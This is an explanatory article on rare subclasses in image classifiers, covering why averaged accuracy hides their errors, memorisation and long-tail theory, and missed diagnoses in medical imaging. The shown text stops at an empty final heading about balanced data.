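# Rare subclasses in deep neural network classifiers: why they cause errors, how to find them, and how to flag likely mistakes at run time

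## What is a rare subclass, and how can high accuracy hide one?

A rare subclass is a part of a class with few training examples, even though the whole class has many. For example, a training set may contain thousands of photographs of cats but only a few hundred of white cats. Counting the examples in each class does not reveal this shortage. A classifier trained on these photographs tends to make more mistakes on white cats than on other cats, but because white cats are few, those mistakes barely lower its overall accuracy. Researchers have found this problem in medical imaging, face analysis and automated driving, often under other names.

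### How a deep classifier works

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Developers collect training examples, which are pictures labelled with their correct class, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its outputs agree with the labels. Paterson and Calinescu (2019) studied two image classifiers in *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Neural Network Classifiers*. One reads handwritten digits and was trained on the 60,000 small greyscale images in MNIST, a standard collection with ten classes, 0 to 9. The other separates cats from dogs and was trained on 25,000 colour photographs.

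Both are deep neural networks, which process their input through a series of layers made up of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies a fixed function to it. The result is the neuron's activation. A common function replaces negative sums with zero, so for any given picture some neurons are active and the rest output zero.

The penultimate layer is the last layer before the output, and its activations are the features the network uses to decide the class. In the digit classifier this layer has 128 neurons, so it represents a picture of 784 pixels as a list of 128 numbers. The output layer uses these numbers to compute one score per class. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. The class with the highest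 number is the prediction, and that number is the softmax confidence. The formula does not guarantee that predictions with a confidence of 0.95 are correct 95% of the time.

Developers measure the network's accuracy by running it on a test set, labelled examples kept out of training, and counting the share it gets right. The York digit classifier scored 99.13% on 10,000 test images, and the cat-and-dog classifier scored 89.46% on 4,989. Test sets usually come from the same source as the training data, so a kind of picture that is scarce in one is also scarce in the other. This is a large part of why high accuracy can hide a rare subclass.

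### The rare subclass

Under the York definition, a rare subclass is a thinly sampled region of a class that is otherwise well represented in the training and test data. Most MNIST contributors write a 4 with an open top, but some close it into a triangle. The triangular form accounts for 377 of the 5,842 training fours, about 6%, according to the paper's 2021 revision. Light-coloured cats make up less than 10% of the cat photographs. Neither dataset has labels for stroke shape or fur colour.

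The idea of a rare subclass is older than deep learning. In *Mining with Rarity* (2004), Weiss distinguished rare classes from rare cases, which are small but meaningful regions of the data, and noted that a common class can contain rare cases too. He also asked whether rarity is absolute or relative. One per cent of a thousand examples is ten, which is very little to learn from, while one per cent of ten million is a hundred thousand. Both kinds of rarity cause difficulty in his account, and no fixed percentage marks where rarity begins. Rare cases must be meaningful regions because any class can be divided until each piece holds a single picture. The members of a subclass should share something that a person could in principle describe and use to collect more examples.

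### Four neighbouring problems

The familiar problem of class imbalance concerns whole classes. In one of Weiss's examples, only 41 of 937 satellite images contain oil slicks. Developers can detect class imbalance by counting labels and compensate by giving the small class more weight. Counting labels doesn't reveal a rare subclass, however, and weighting the whole class doesn't correct for one. If white cats are rare among the cat pictures, doubling the weight of every cat picture leaves the ratio of white to dark cats unchanged. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write the probability of a label, given a picture, as a product of three factors: how strongly the essential features point to the label, how the picture's other attributes are distributed within the label, and how frequent the label is. Class imbalance distorts the third factor, while a rare subclass distorts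 the second and can do so even when all classes are the same size.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that two of five models for reading chest X-rays detected no collapsed lungs. Average accuracy conceals this failure, but a table of results by diagnosis reveals it. A similar table would reveal failures on white cats only if someone had already thought to divide cats by colour.

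An out-of-distribution input comes from outside the population that supplied the training data, such as a photograph of a dog given to a digit classifier. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) distinguishes rare but valid examples, which lie where the probability density of the data is low but above zero, from out-of-distribution examples, which lie where it is zero. A developer may want to filter out the dog photograph, but should keep the triangular 4 and perhaps look for more like it. The two cases are harder to separate in practice, because nobody knows the true distribution. A training set without white cats looks the same whether white cats are uncommon or do not exist. Yang and colleagues treat attributes with no training examples as a separate, harder type of problem.

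Mislabelled data are examples with the wrong class attached, such as an ordinary picture of a dog labelled as a cat. An example from a rare subclass has the right label but looks unusual for its class. The two can be very hard to tell apart from the data alone. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, a 2024 survey, identifies this as the main difficulty wherever examples are scattered and their labels disagree.

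In denser regions, according to the survey, a label that disagrees with many surrounding labels is probably an error. In Weiss's example, four wrong labels inside a large region leave the learned boundary unchanged, while two inside a rare region are enough for the learner to miss that region. Automatic cleaning that deletes suspicious examples may also delete a rare subclass, because its examples can look mislabelled. The York volunteers met the same ambiguity when nine groups of them inspected unusual sevens, and one group remarked that some had the wrong label.

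A subclass can also be hard for reasons other than rarity. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term hidden stratification for unlabeled subclasses on which a model may perform differently without anyone noticing. They list low frequency as one of four causes, along with poor labels, subtle visual features and misleading cues. In their limb X-rays, images with implanted hardware had a prevalence of just 11%, yet the network separated them from normal images better than it did abnormal images in general. It did much worse on degenerative joint disease, which had a prevalence of 43%. *FairLLaVA* (2026) found that models describing chest X-rays almost always did best on Black patients, who had less than half as many examples as the largest group. A low count therefore doesn't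 establish that a model makes more errors on a subclass, so the error rate has to be measured.

### What averaging conceals

Suppose a test set of 10,000 images contains 500 from a rare subclass.

| Part of the test set | Images | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Common | 9,500 | 99% | 95 |
| Rare subclass | 500 | 70% | 150 |
| All | 10,000 | 97.55% | 245 |

The overall accuracy of 97.55% hides a high error rate on the rare subclass. That subclass makes up 5% of the images but accounts for 150 of the 245 errors, or 61%. An image from it is thirty times as likely to be misclassified as a common one.

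Overall accuracy is a weighted average. If the rare subclass has share *p* of the test set, then

overall accuracy = (1 − *p*) × common accuracy + *p* × rare accuracy.

The rare subclass therefore pulls the total below the common accuracy by *p* times the gap between the two, which here is 0.05 × 29 = 1.45 points. With a share of 1%, the same gap would lower the total by only 0.29 points, which a developer could easily attribute to chance. Overall accuracy can even rise while the subclass gets worse. If retraining raises accuracy on the common images to 99.6% and lowers it on the rare ones to 60%, the total rises to 97.62%, and anyone choosing by overall accuracy would pick the model that does worse on white cats.

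Worst-subclass accuracy avoids this averaging because it is the lowest accuracy on any single subclass, which in the example is 70%. Many papers call it worst-group accuracy or robust accuracy. In a standard demonstration, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds that was 97.3% accurate on average but 60.0% accurate on the worst of four groups. The same network classified every training image correctly, so checking each group's training accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, had only 56 of the 4,795 training images, but it also had backgrounds typical of landbirds, so rarity was not the only difficulty.

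Recent models show similar gaps. *CIFA* (Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that classify faces by gender, and one with 92.34% accuracy overall had only 65.91% accuracy on its worst subgroup. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models that link images and text. Among models that scored within about two points of each other on ImageNet, a general recognition test, worst-group accuracy on a set of composite car pictures ranged from 31.2% to 86.4%. Those pictures test the effect of misleading backgrounds and objects more than the effect of rarity, but the results show that a model with good average accuracy can still do poorly on its weakest group.

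Worst-group accuracy requires someone to know the subclasses and label them in the test set. It is also noisy for small subclasses: at 95% confidence, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way on 500 images and about 20 points on 20 images. Taking the minimum over many small groups tends to pick out a group that scored low by chance, which is why Aslam and colleagues rank only groups above a minimum size. Yang and colleagues also found that raising worst-group accuracy can lower other measures, including the worst precision, where precision is the share of predictions of a class that are correct.

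### Why sex and age are not enough

Many rare subclasses match no legally protected attribute, such as sex, age, race or religion, and many match nothing that anyone recorded. The York paper mentions traffic signs photographed in unusual combinations of weather and light, and handwriting altered by Parkinson's disease; fur colour is another example. Breaking results down by protected attributes is still worth doing, but it can miss these subclasses.

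Recording more attributes helps only up to a point, because some failures may appear only when attributes are combined. The face classifier of Aslam and colleagues still had 86.59% accuracy under the worst single lighting or image-quality condition. They found the drop to 65.91% only when they combined such conditions with demographic attributes. Each added yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so ten attributes and two classes make 2,048 groups. A test set of 10,000 images would average fewer than five images per group.

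Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, compared the two approaches on chest X-rays with unusually rich records. Accuracy was 0.88 for men and 0.87 for women, and it ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across all the recorded groups. When an algorithm formed the groups from image features and the model's predictions, the range widened to between 0.61 and 0.92, and some groups matched no recorded attribute. The 0.61 figure needs some caution because that group is distinguished mainly by the model having labeled nearly every X-ray in it positive. Without that group, the lowest accuracy is 0.76, slightly below the lowest for any recorded group.

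Developers therefore need to find rare subclasses that nobody has labelled, compensate for them in training, and flag doubtful predictions at run time to cover the subclasses that the search missed. Paterson and Calinescu proposed one measure for all three tasks, the commonality score. It ranges from 0 to 1 and compares the neurons an input activates with those that training examples of the predicted class often activate.

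## Why do networks make more errors where training examples are sparse?

A rare subclass can also be hard for other reasons, so one way to test the effect of rarity is to make an ordinary subclass rare. The University of York group describes such a test on a website that accompanies their paper. They relabelled the MNIST digits as odd or even, so that each class had five unlabelled subclasses, one per digit, and used a small network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons. They then picked one digit, discarded each of its images with probability 0.8, trained the network on the remaining data and measured its error rate on each digit. They did this 30 times for every digit.

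The network misclassified every digit more often when that digit was rare. Errors rose by a factor of between 1.6, for zero, and 5.1, for nine. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so about 1,200 images of the rare digit should have remained. (The website gives 10,000 and 2,000, which is inconsistent with the 60,000 training images it lists.) Class imbalance is unlikely to explain the fivefold rise for nine, because discarding most of the nines still leaves about 46% odd numbers and 54% even. The puzzle is why errors increase when more than a thousand examples remain, and why they increase so much more for some digits than for others.

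### Training on the average

Standard training adjusts a network to minimise its average loss over all training examples. The loss on an example is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. A rare subclass has as little weight in the average as in overall accuracy, so a small reduction in loss on the other examples can outweigh a large loss on the subclass.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon et al., 2022) gives an example in which this trade-off ruins accuracy on the rare subclasses. Each input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Each of the two classes has a common subclass and a rare one, which makes up a share α of the class. Each subclass is a Gaussian cluster, a round cloud of points densest at its centre. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ and predicts the positive class if the sum is above zero. The last two columns give the sums at the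 cluster centres for two choices of weights.

| Subclass | Centre | Share of class | x₁ + x₂ | −x₁ + 4x₂ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive, common | (4, 4) | 1 − α | 8 | 12 |
| Positive, rare | (−4, 2) | α | −2 | 12 |
| Negative, common | (−4, −4) | 1 − α | −8 | −12 |
| Negative, rare | (4, −2) | α | 2 | −12 |

Equal weights put the common clusters as far from the decision boundary as possible, but they put both rare clusters on the wrong side. The second choice classifies all four clusters correctly. As α shrinks towards 0, the weights that minimise the average loss approach equal weights, and accuracy on the worst subclass falls towards 0 in proportion to α. Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst subclass, leads to the second choice, and its worst-subclass accuracy is 1 minus a term of order α. It requires a subclass label for each training example.

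The construction assumes a linear model, clusters whose standard deviation is also α, and a fixed limit on the length of the weight vector. If the length is at most 1, minimising the average loss misclassifies the rare clusters only when α is below about 0.4%. If the length can reach 2, the threshold drops to about 0.002%. With a longer weight vector, the loss on the common clusters is close to zero, so most of the remaining loss comes from the rare ones, and further training has to reduce it there. The example therefore proves that average-loss training can produce a classifier that misclassifies a subclass another classifier of the same kind would get right. It can't be used to predict how rare a subclass must be before the same happens in a deep network.

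Sohoni and colleagues distinguish this effect of imbalance from inherent hardness, which they define as the lowest worst-subclass error that any model could achieve. Some subclasses closely resemble another class, and reweighting the training examples won't change that. The York ratios compare each digit with itself, so they mostly reflect imbalance. But imbalance and inherent hardness probably interact. Many handwritten nines look like fours, which are even, so a network trained on few nines can easily label them as even. By contrast, few other digits look much like a zero.

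### The long tail

Averaging can't be the whole explanation for deep networks, because they often fit the rare training examples too. The waterbird network of Sagawa and colleagues did, but what it learned from those examples did not carry over to new images.

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) attributes much of the error in modern classifiers to kinds of input that appear at most once in the training set. He models each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, show many species, close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few of these combinations are common, but the many rare ones, known as the long tail, can together make up a substantial share of the data. Feldman's subpopulations need not match any category a person would recognise, so they can be much finer than a rare subclass such as white cats.

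Suppose a training set has 1,000 images and a subpopulation makes up 1/1,000 of the data. The probability that any one image comes from outside the subpopulation is 0.999, so the probability that all 1,000 do is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If 200 such subpopulations make up 20% of the data, about 74 of them will have no training examples, and about 7% of test inputs will come from those 74. By a similar calculation, another 74 or so will have exactly one training example.

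The chance that a training set contains no example of a given form falls quickly as the expected number of examples rises, from about 5% when three are expected to 0.7% when five are. This may partly explain why errors on nines increased in the York experiment with 1,200 nines left in the training set. Nines come in many forms. If five examples of a form are expected in the full training set, only one is expected after the thinning, so the chance that the form is absent rises from 0.7% to 37%.

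### Why a network memorises single examples

Feldman also gives a definition of memorisation. For a training set *S* and its *i*-th example, with input *xᵢ* and label *yᵢ*, the memorisation value is

mem(*i*) = Pr[a network trained on *S* assigns *yᵢ* to *xᵢ*] − Pr[a network trained on *S* without example *i* assigns *yᵢ* to *xᵢ*].

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the parameters' random starting values. If networks trained with a certain picture of a cat label it correctly 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 20% of the time, its memorisation value is 0.75. An ordinary picture of a cat has a value near 0, because networks can learn to label it correctly from the other cat pictures. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised if its value is above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

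A training example that resembles no other may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. Memorising its label then improves predictions on the whole subpopulation and lowers the overall error by something on the order of 1/*n*. But if the subpopulation is so rare that the classifier will hardly ever encounter it again, memorising the label gains almost nothing. A single example doesn't reveal how frequent its subpopulation is. Its label may also be wrong, and the rest of the data offers no way to check. A learning algorithm therefore has to memorise the useless examples too in order to benefit from the useful ones.

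Feldman turns this into a lower bound:

expected error ≥ best achievable error + *τ* × expected number of lone training examples misclassified.

A lone example is the only training example from its subpopulation, and *τ* is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has exactly one training example. In the arithmetic above, *τ* is 1/1,000, so a classifier that got all 74 lone examples wrong would have about 7 points of extra error. Feldman uses the example of a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are lone and *τ* is about 0.47/*n*. For ten equal classes, the best achievable error is about 15%, and failing to fit the lone examples adds about 7 points.

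The bound assumes that, for many subpopulations, the learner cannot predict the label before seeing an example, and that learning one example improves its predictions on others from the same subpopulation. Feldman proves that the second assumption holds for certain linear classifiers, but only argues that it is likely to hold for deep networks.

The claim that rare and noisy examples look alike also applies only to what the data alone reveal. According to *APEX* (2026), D'souza and colleagues found in 2021 that networks learn the two kinds differently during training, which might offer a way to separate them. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise work that treats atypical and mislabelled examples as the same. They warn that suppressing the memorisation of noise can lose valid examples, much as automatic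 cleaning can.

### Testing the theory on image benchmarks

Computing memorisation values directly would require retraining the network many times without each example, which means millions of training runs for 50,000 examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) reduced the computation by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the training set. Any given example is in the training data of about 70% of the networks and missing from the rest. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on that example estimates its memorisation value, and the difference in their accuracy on a test image estimates the example's influence on that image.

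They trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (small colour pictures in 100 classes) and 2,000 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, about 32% of training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even though some were outliers or had wrong labels.

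The theory also predicts that memorising a single training image helps a network classify particular test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
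| Test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts. When Feldman and Zhang removed the influential training images from CIFAR-100, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of that drop came from the 888 affected test images, on which accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. MNIST has few such pairs of influential training images and affected test images because it has much less variety and far more images per class than CIFAR-100.

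Some of this effect comes from how the datasets were assembled. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, especially in CIFAR-100, and a deployed classifier will rarely receive a near-duplicate of its training data. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those were similar pictures that didn't come from the same series.

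Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its penultimate-layer features and retrained only the output layer on random subsets. Only 38 training images then had a memorisation value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Most of the memorisation had already happened in the features, where memorised images ended up close to ordinary members of their class. For methods that read the penultimate layer, this means a rare training image can look typical simply because the network was trained on it, while a new image of the same kind may still look unusual.

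### When memorising helps and when it hurts

A model must be flexible enough to fit rare examples. Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*, analysed a case in which the positive class is a single cluster and the negative class has a common cluster on one side of it and a rare one on the other, so no straight boundary can separate the classes. If the common cluster makes up a share *p* of the negative class, a linear classifier keeps an error of about (1 − *p*)/2 however far apart the clusters are. With *p* at 0.9, the error is about 5% because the classifier gets the whole rare cluster wrong. A classifier that fits a separate Gaussian to the rare cluster can bring its error close to zero, though its advantage shrinks as the rare cluster gets smaller. In Sohoni's example, better training would have fixed the errors on rare subclasses, but here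 the linear model has to be replaced. The more flexible classifier was, however, given the correct number of clusters and their sizes and spread.

A model has to memorise more when it has fewer examples. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) proves this for the task of recognising members of a Gaussian cluster from *n* examples, each consisting of *d* numbers. Any reasonably accurate learner must retain on the order of *d*/*n* bits of information about its particular examples, beyond what it learns about the cluster itself. A subpopulation with ten examples thus requires roughly a tenth of the memorisation that a subpopulation with one example does. In a dataset with many clusters, the smallest clusters require the most memorisation.

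In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress memorisation. They gave every training image an additional random label and added a second output to the network to predict it. Random labels follow no pattern, so the second output can predict them only if the network's features identify individual images. On ImageNet, it predicted about 70% of them correctly. Becker and colleagues then penalised the rest of the network for producing features that made these predictions possible. With the penalty, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5% on the full ImageNet, but it fell on CIFAR-100 and did not improve on smaller portions of ImageNet. On a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few images, the network could no longer recognise those classes. This test covered rare classes, but the same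 mechanism should apply to rare subclasses.

The gain on the full ImageNet may not contradict Feldman and Zhang's finding that memorised ImageNet images are unusually valuable, because the network had not stopped memorising. When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty to the last of the network's twelve layers, memorisation increased in some of the earlier ones. Accuracy did not improve when they applied it to all twelve layers.

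Memorising does most harm when the network also relies on misleading cues. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, analysed networks that learn a simple rule for the majority and memorise the exceptions. If the rule relies on a misleading cue, such as the background behind a bird, memorising the exceptions can bring the training loss to zero, and nothing then pushes the network to learn the real pattern. The waterbird network fits this description, as does the observation in *FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) that standard training tends to generalise well on majority groups while memorising examples from minority groups.

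### Why some rare subclasses lose nothing

Networks sometimes do better on inputs that the training data don't cover than Feldman's model predicts. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add three handwritten digits, with nines the rarest. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results could add triples that had never occurred in training, provided it had seen each digit often enough. A network that processed all three as one picture did much worse. In another test, the researchers inserted handwritten characters that each appeared only once in the training data. Networks of the first design could still handle new pictures containing two of these characters, but only if they had memorised the originals. A network may therefore be able to handle a rare combination, such as an unusual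 traffic sign in unusual light, without training examples of that combination, if it has learned the parts and its design lets it combine them.

Other subclasses do well because the network treats them like the rest of their class. *Representation Matters* (2021) fitted a formula in which a group's error depends on both the number of training examples from that group and the total number, so a group can benefit from data about others. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested when this happens by varying one subgroup's share of a fixed-size training set from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the training data contained only older patients or none. On skin lesion images, accuracy for images from one source was almost 10% lower when the training data had none from that source.

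According to Alloula and colleagues, if two subgroups of the same class have nearly the same distribution of features in the penultimate layer, the output layer can't treat them very differently, so training examples of one can substitute for examples of the other. They measured the difference between the distributions by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They proved that if this distance is at most ε within each class, then changing the subgroups' shares of the training data and retraining the output layer changes a subgroup's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. Across their datasets, accuracy on a subgroup depended more on its share of the training data when the subgroups were further apart. This was also true when they trained entire networks from scratch.

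One of their tests used the same task as the York experiment, sorting MNIST digits into odd and even, but with the digits coloured red or green. Accuracy on red digits hardly depended on how many red digits the training data contained. Accuracy on digits below five fell sharply as their share of the training data shrank, and the same was true of digits above five. A network can ignore colour when sorting odd from even, but it has to roughly identify the digit. This explains why removing training examples of a digit did so much damage in the York experiment. It also means that a shortage of white cats in the training data is a risk only if the network's features for white cats differ from those for other cats.

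This study often found small effects, and it divided each dataset into only two subgroups at a time. Measuring the distance requires subgroup labels, so a developer can't do it for an unlabelled rare subclass until someone has found that subclass. Estimates from few examples also tend to be too high, and the smallest skin-lesion group had only 60 images.

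## What harm do unnoticed subclasses cause?

Mistaking a white cat for a dog does little damage, but a medical classifier can perform worst on the subclass of patients who most need a diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found this in a network that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays.

### Collapsed lungs without a drain

A lung can collapse when air leaks into the space around it, a condition called pneumothorax. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up on X-rays. A collapsed lung can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. The network's developers had trained it on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The collection had labels for 14 conditions but none for drains.

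A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set as drained or undrained, and the team measured performance on each group.

The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The network gives each X-ray a score for collapsed lung, and its users treat X-rays that score above a chosen threshold as positive. Sensitivity is the share of X-rays with a collapsed lung that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of other X-rays that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random X-ray with a collapsed lung scores higher than a random X-ray without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

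The AUC was 0.87 for all collapsed lungs, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network ranked a treated patient below someone without a collapsed lung in about 6 of every 100 comparisons, and an untreated patient in about 23. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. A hospital that used it to estimate how many new cases the network could catch would overestimate the number.

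The share of positive predictions that were correct was also higher with a drain (0.90) than without (0.60), although this measure partly depends on how common the condition is in each group. The three AUC figures don't fit together exactly. If both groups were compared with the same X-rays of patients who didn't have the condition, the overall AUC would be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. This differs from the reported overall AUC by 0.04, much less than the gap of 0.17 between the groups.

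Rarity alone probably doesn't explain that gap, since a fifth of the collapsed lungs had no drain. The drain is also a misleading cue. It is easy to see and often accompanies a collapsed lung, so a network can score well by detecting it but has much less evidence to use when there is no drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also expected the labels to be more reliable for the drained cases. Their comparison can't separate these causes. Adding untreated patients to the training data would make them less rare, but it would also make the drain a less reliable cue. The York experiment with digits tested rarity more directly because it changed only the number of examples.

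### Subtle fractures and poor labels

The same team examined a network that detects hip fractures on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Its AUC was 0.994, close to the maximum of 1. A radiologist then labelled the fractures by location and appearance.

| Fractures | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 643 | 0.981 |
| By location: pertrochanteric | 319 | 0.997 |
| By location: subcapital | 169 | 0.987 |
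| By location: cervical | 81 | 0.911 |
| By location: subtrochanteric | 29 | 0.957 |
| By appearance: subtle | 38 | 0.900 |

The network missed about 12 fractures. About 7 of these were cervical fractures, which run through the narrow neck of the thigh bone and made up only 13% of the cases. The network missed about one in ten subtle fractures, which were both rare and hard to see. Sensitivity was significantly lower for cervical and subtle fractures than overall. Subtrochanteric fractures were the rarest by location, but sensitivity was higher for them than for cervical fractures, so errors did not simply increase with rarity. However, there were only 29 subtrochanteric cases, so one more or one fewer miss would change their sensitivity by more than 3 points.

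Poor labels may also help explain why the team's limb X-ray network did badly on degenerative joint disease, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.91 overall. Only 60% of the X-rays showing the disease were labeled "abnormal", compared with 92% of those showing a fracture. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave minor findings out of the reports used to make the labels. They considered the network's errors on these X-rays unlikely to hurt patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. The size of a performance gap is therefore not a reliable guide to the harm it causes. The hip-fracture gap was smaller, but a missed fracture can leave a patient without treatment.

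### Who gets missed in 2026

*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines which patients a chest X-ray model misses once a threshold turns its scores into decisions. The rare findings are whole classes, so the problem is partly class imbalance. Dividing each finding by sex, age, race or insurance produces even smaller groups.

The study used two chest X-ray datasets, VinDr-CXR from Vietnam and MIMIC-CXR from the United States. The usual threshold was the value that best balanced sensitivity against precision on separate validation data. The lower threshold was the value that maximised sensitivity in the worst-off patient group while keeping at least 5% of positive predictions correct.

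| | VinDr-CXR | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Test X-rays | 1,500 | 78,946 |
| Rare findings, out of all labels | 5 of 15 | 13 of 40 |
| Test cases per rare finding | 3–19 | 48–454 |
| Missed: standard training, usual threshold | 66.5% | 85.9% |
| Missed in the worst age group | 82.2% | 94.9% |
| Missed: reweighted training, usual threshold | 47.1% | 86.6% |
| Missed: same reweighted model, lower threshold | 26.9% | 74.1% |

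The last two rows use the same model and the same scores, so the difference in results comes entirely from the threshold. Lowering it considerably reduced the number of missed patients, but a developer who measured only how well the model ranks X-rays would see no change. The lower threshold also raised the number of alerts for rare findings on VinDr-CXR from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 X-rays, and someone has to check them. Requiring 10% of positive predictions to be correct reduced this to 18.2 alerts, and the model missed 31.3% of the findings. On MIMIC-CXR, the model missed about three quarters of the rare findings even at the lower threshold.

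The VinDr-CXR figures are imprecise because its test set has only 56 cases of rare findings. The first model missed 17 of 19 calcifications, and the last missed 3. Misses also fell from 9 to 1 among the 11 consolidations, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Results for the 7 cases of collapsed lung barely changed. There were only 3 cases of atelectasis, another form of lung collapse. The published figures are consistent with an unweighted average of the miss rates for the five findings. In such an average, one more missed atelectasis would raise the overall miss rate by nearly 7 percentage points.

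The patient groups are smaller still, often with five cases or fewer. After the threshold change, the miss rate was 15.7% for the worse-off sex but 26.9% for all patients. Missing records may explain why the worse-off sex had a lower miss rate than patients overall, since only 49% of the test images had a usable entry for sex and only 31% had an age. Pham and colleagues therefore treat the results for individual diseases as rough signals. The much larger MIMIC-CXR test set gives stronger evidence that models miss most rare findings and that some patient groups fare worse than average.

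### From missing images to bias against people

When a subclass with few training examples is a group of people, the classifier's extra errors on that group become a form of discrimination, even if nobody intended it. For example, researchers build medical image collections from the photographs they can get of patients who visit clinics. If a group is scarce in those collections, developers may release a model without noticing that it works less well for that group. Patients in the group then get more missed diagnoses or unnecessary examinations.

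Large collections of skin photographs, for example, consist mostly of lighter skin. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled the six studies in their review that reported results by skin tone. The AUC was 0.89 for lighter skin (Fitzpatrick types I–III) and 0.82 for darker skin (types IV–VI), a statistically significant difference. This comparison can't prove that the shortage of darker-skin images caused the gap, because cameras and diseases may also differ between the groups.

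Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*. They trained networks to recognise malignant skin lesions, varied the share of women in training sets of equal size from 0% to 100%, and tested every network on equal numbers of men and women. The standard network did clearly better on men when the training set had 5% women, but about equally well on both sexes when it had equal numbers or only 5% men. Surprisingly, the same degree of under-representation therefore harmed women but not men. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds but ran no significance tests.

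Training images can also be scarce for part of a demographic category. In *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025), accuracy within the lightest skin category was lower for tones with fewer training images. This is a correlation, and images at the end of the colour scale may be unusual in other ways. But if having fewer images is the cause, giving each category the same number of images would not remove the shortage within a category.

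Such gaps often go unnoticed because manufacturers rarely report results by group. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found information on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4% of them and on age groups for fewer than 19%. Comparing only recorded groups can also understate the gaps, as it did for accuracy in the team's own chest X-ray test. The model's sensitivity to enlarged hearts ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 across recorded groups, but from 0.10 to 0.98 across groups that an algorithm formed partly from the model's predictions. In one of the algorithm's groups, marked by tubes and other support devices, the model was 91% accurate but detected only 15% of the enlarged hearts.

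### Does balanced data close the gap?

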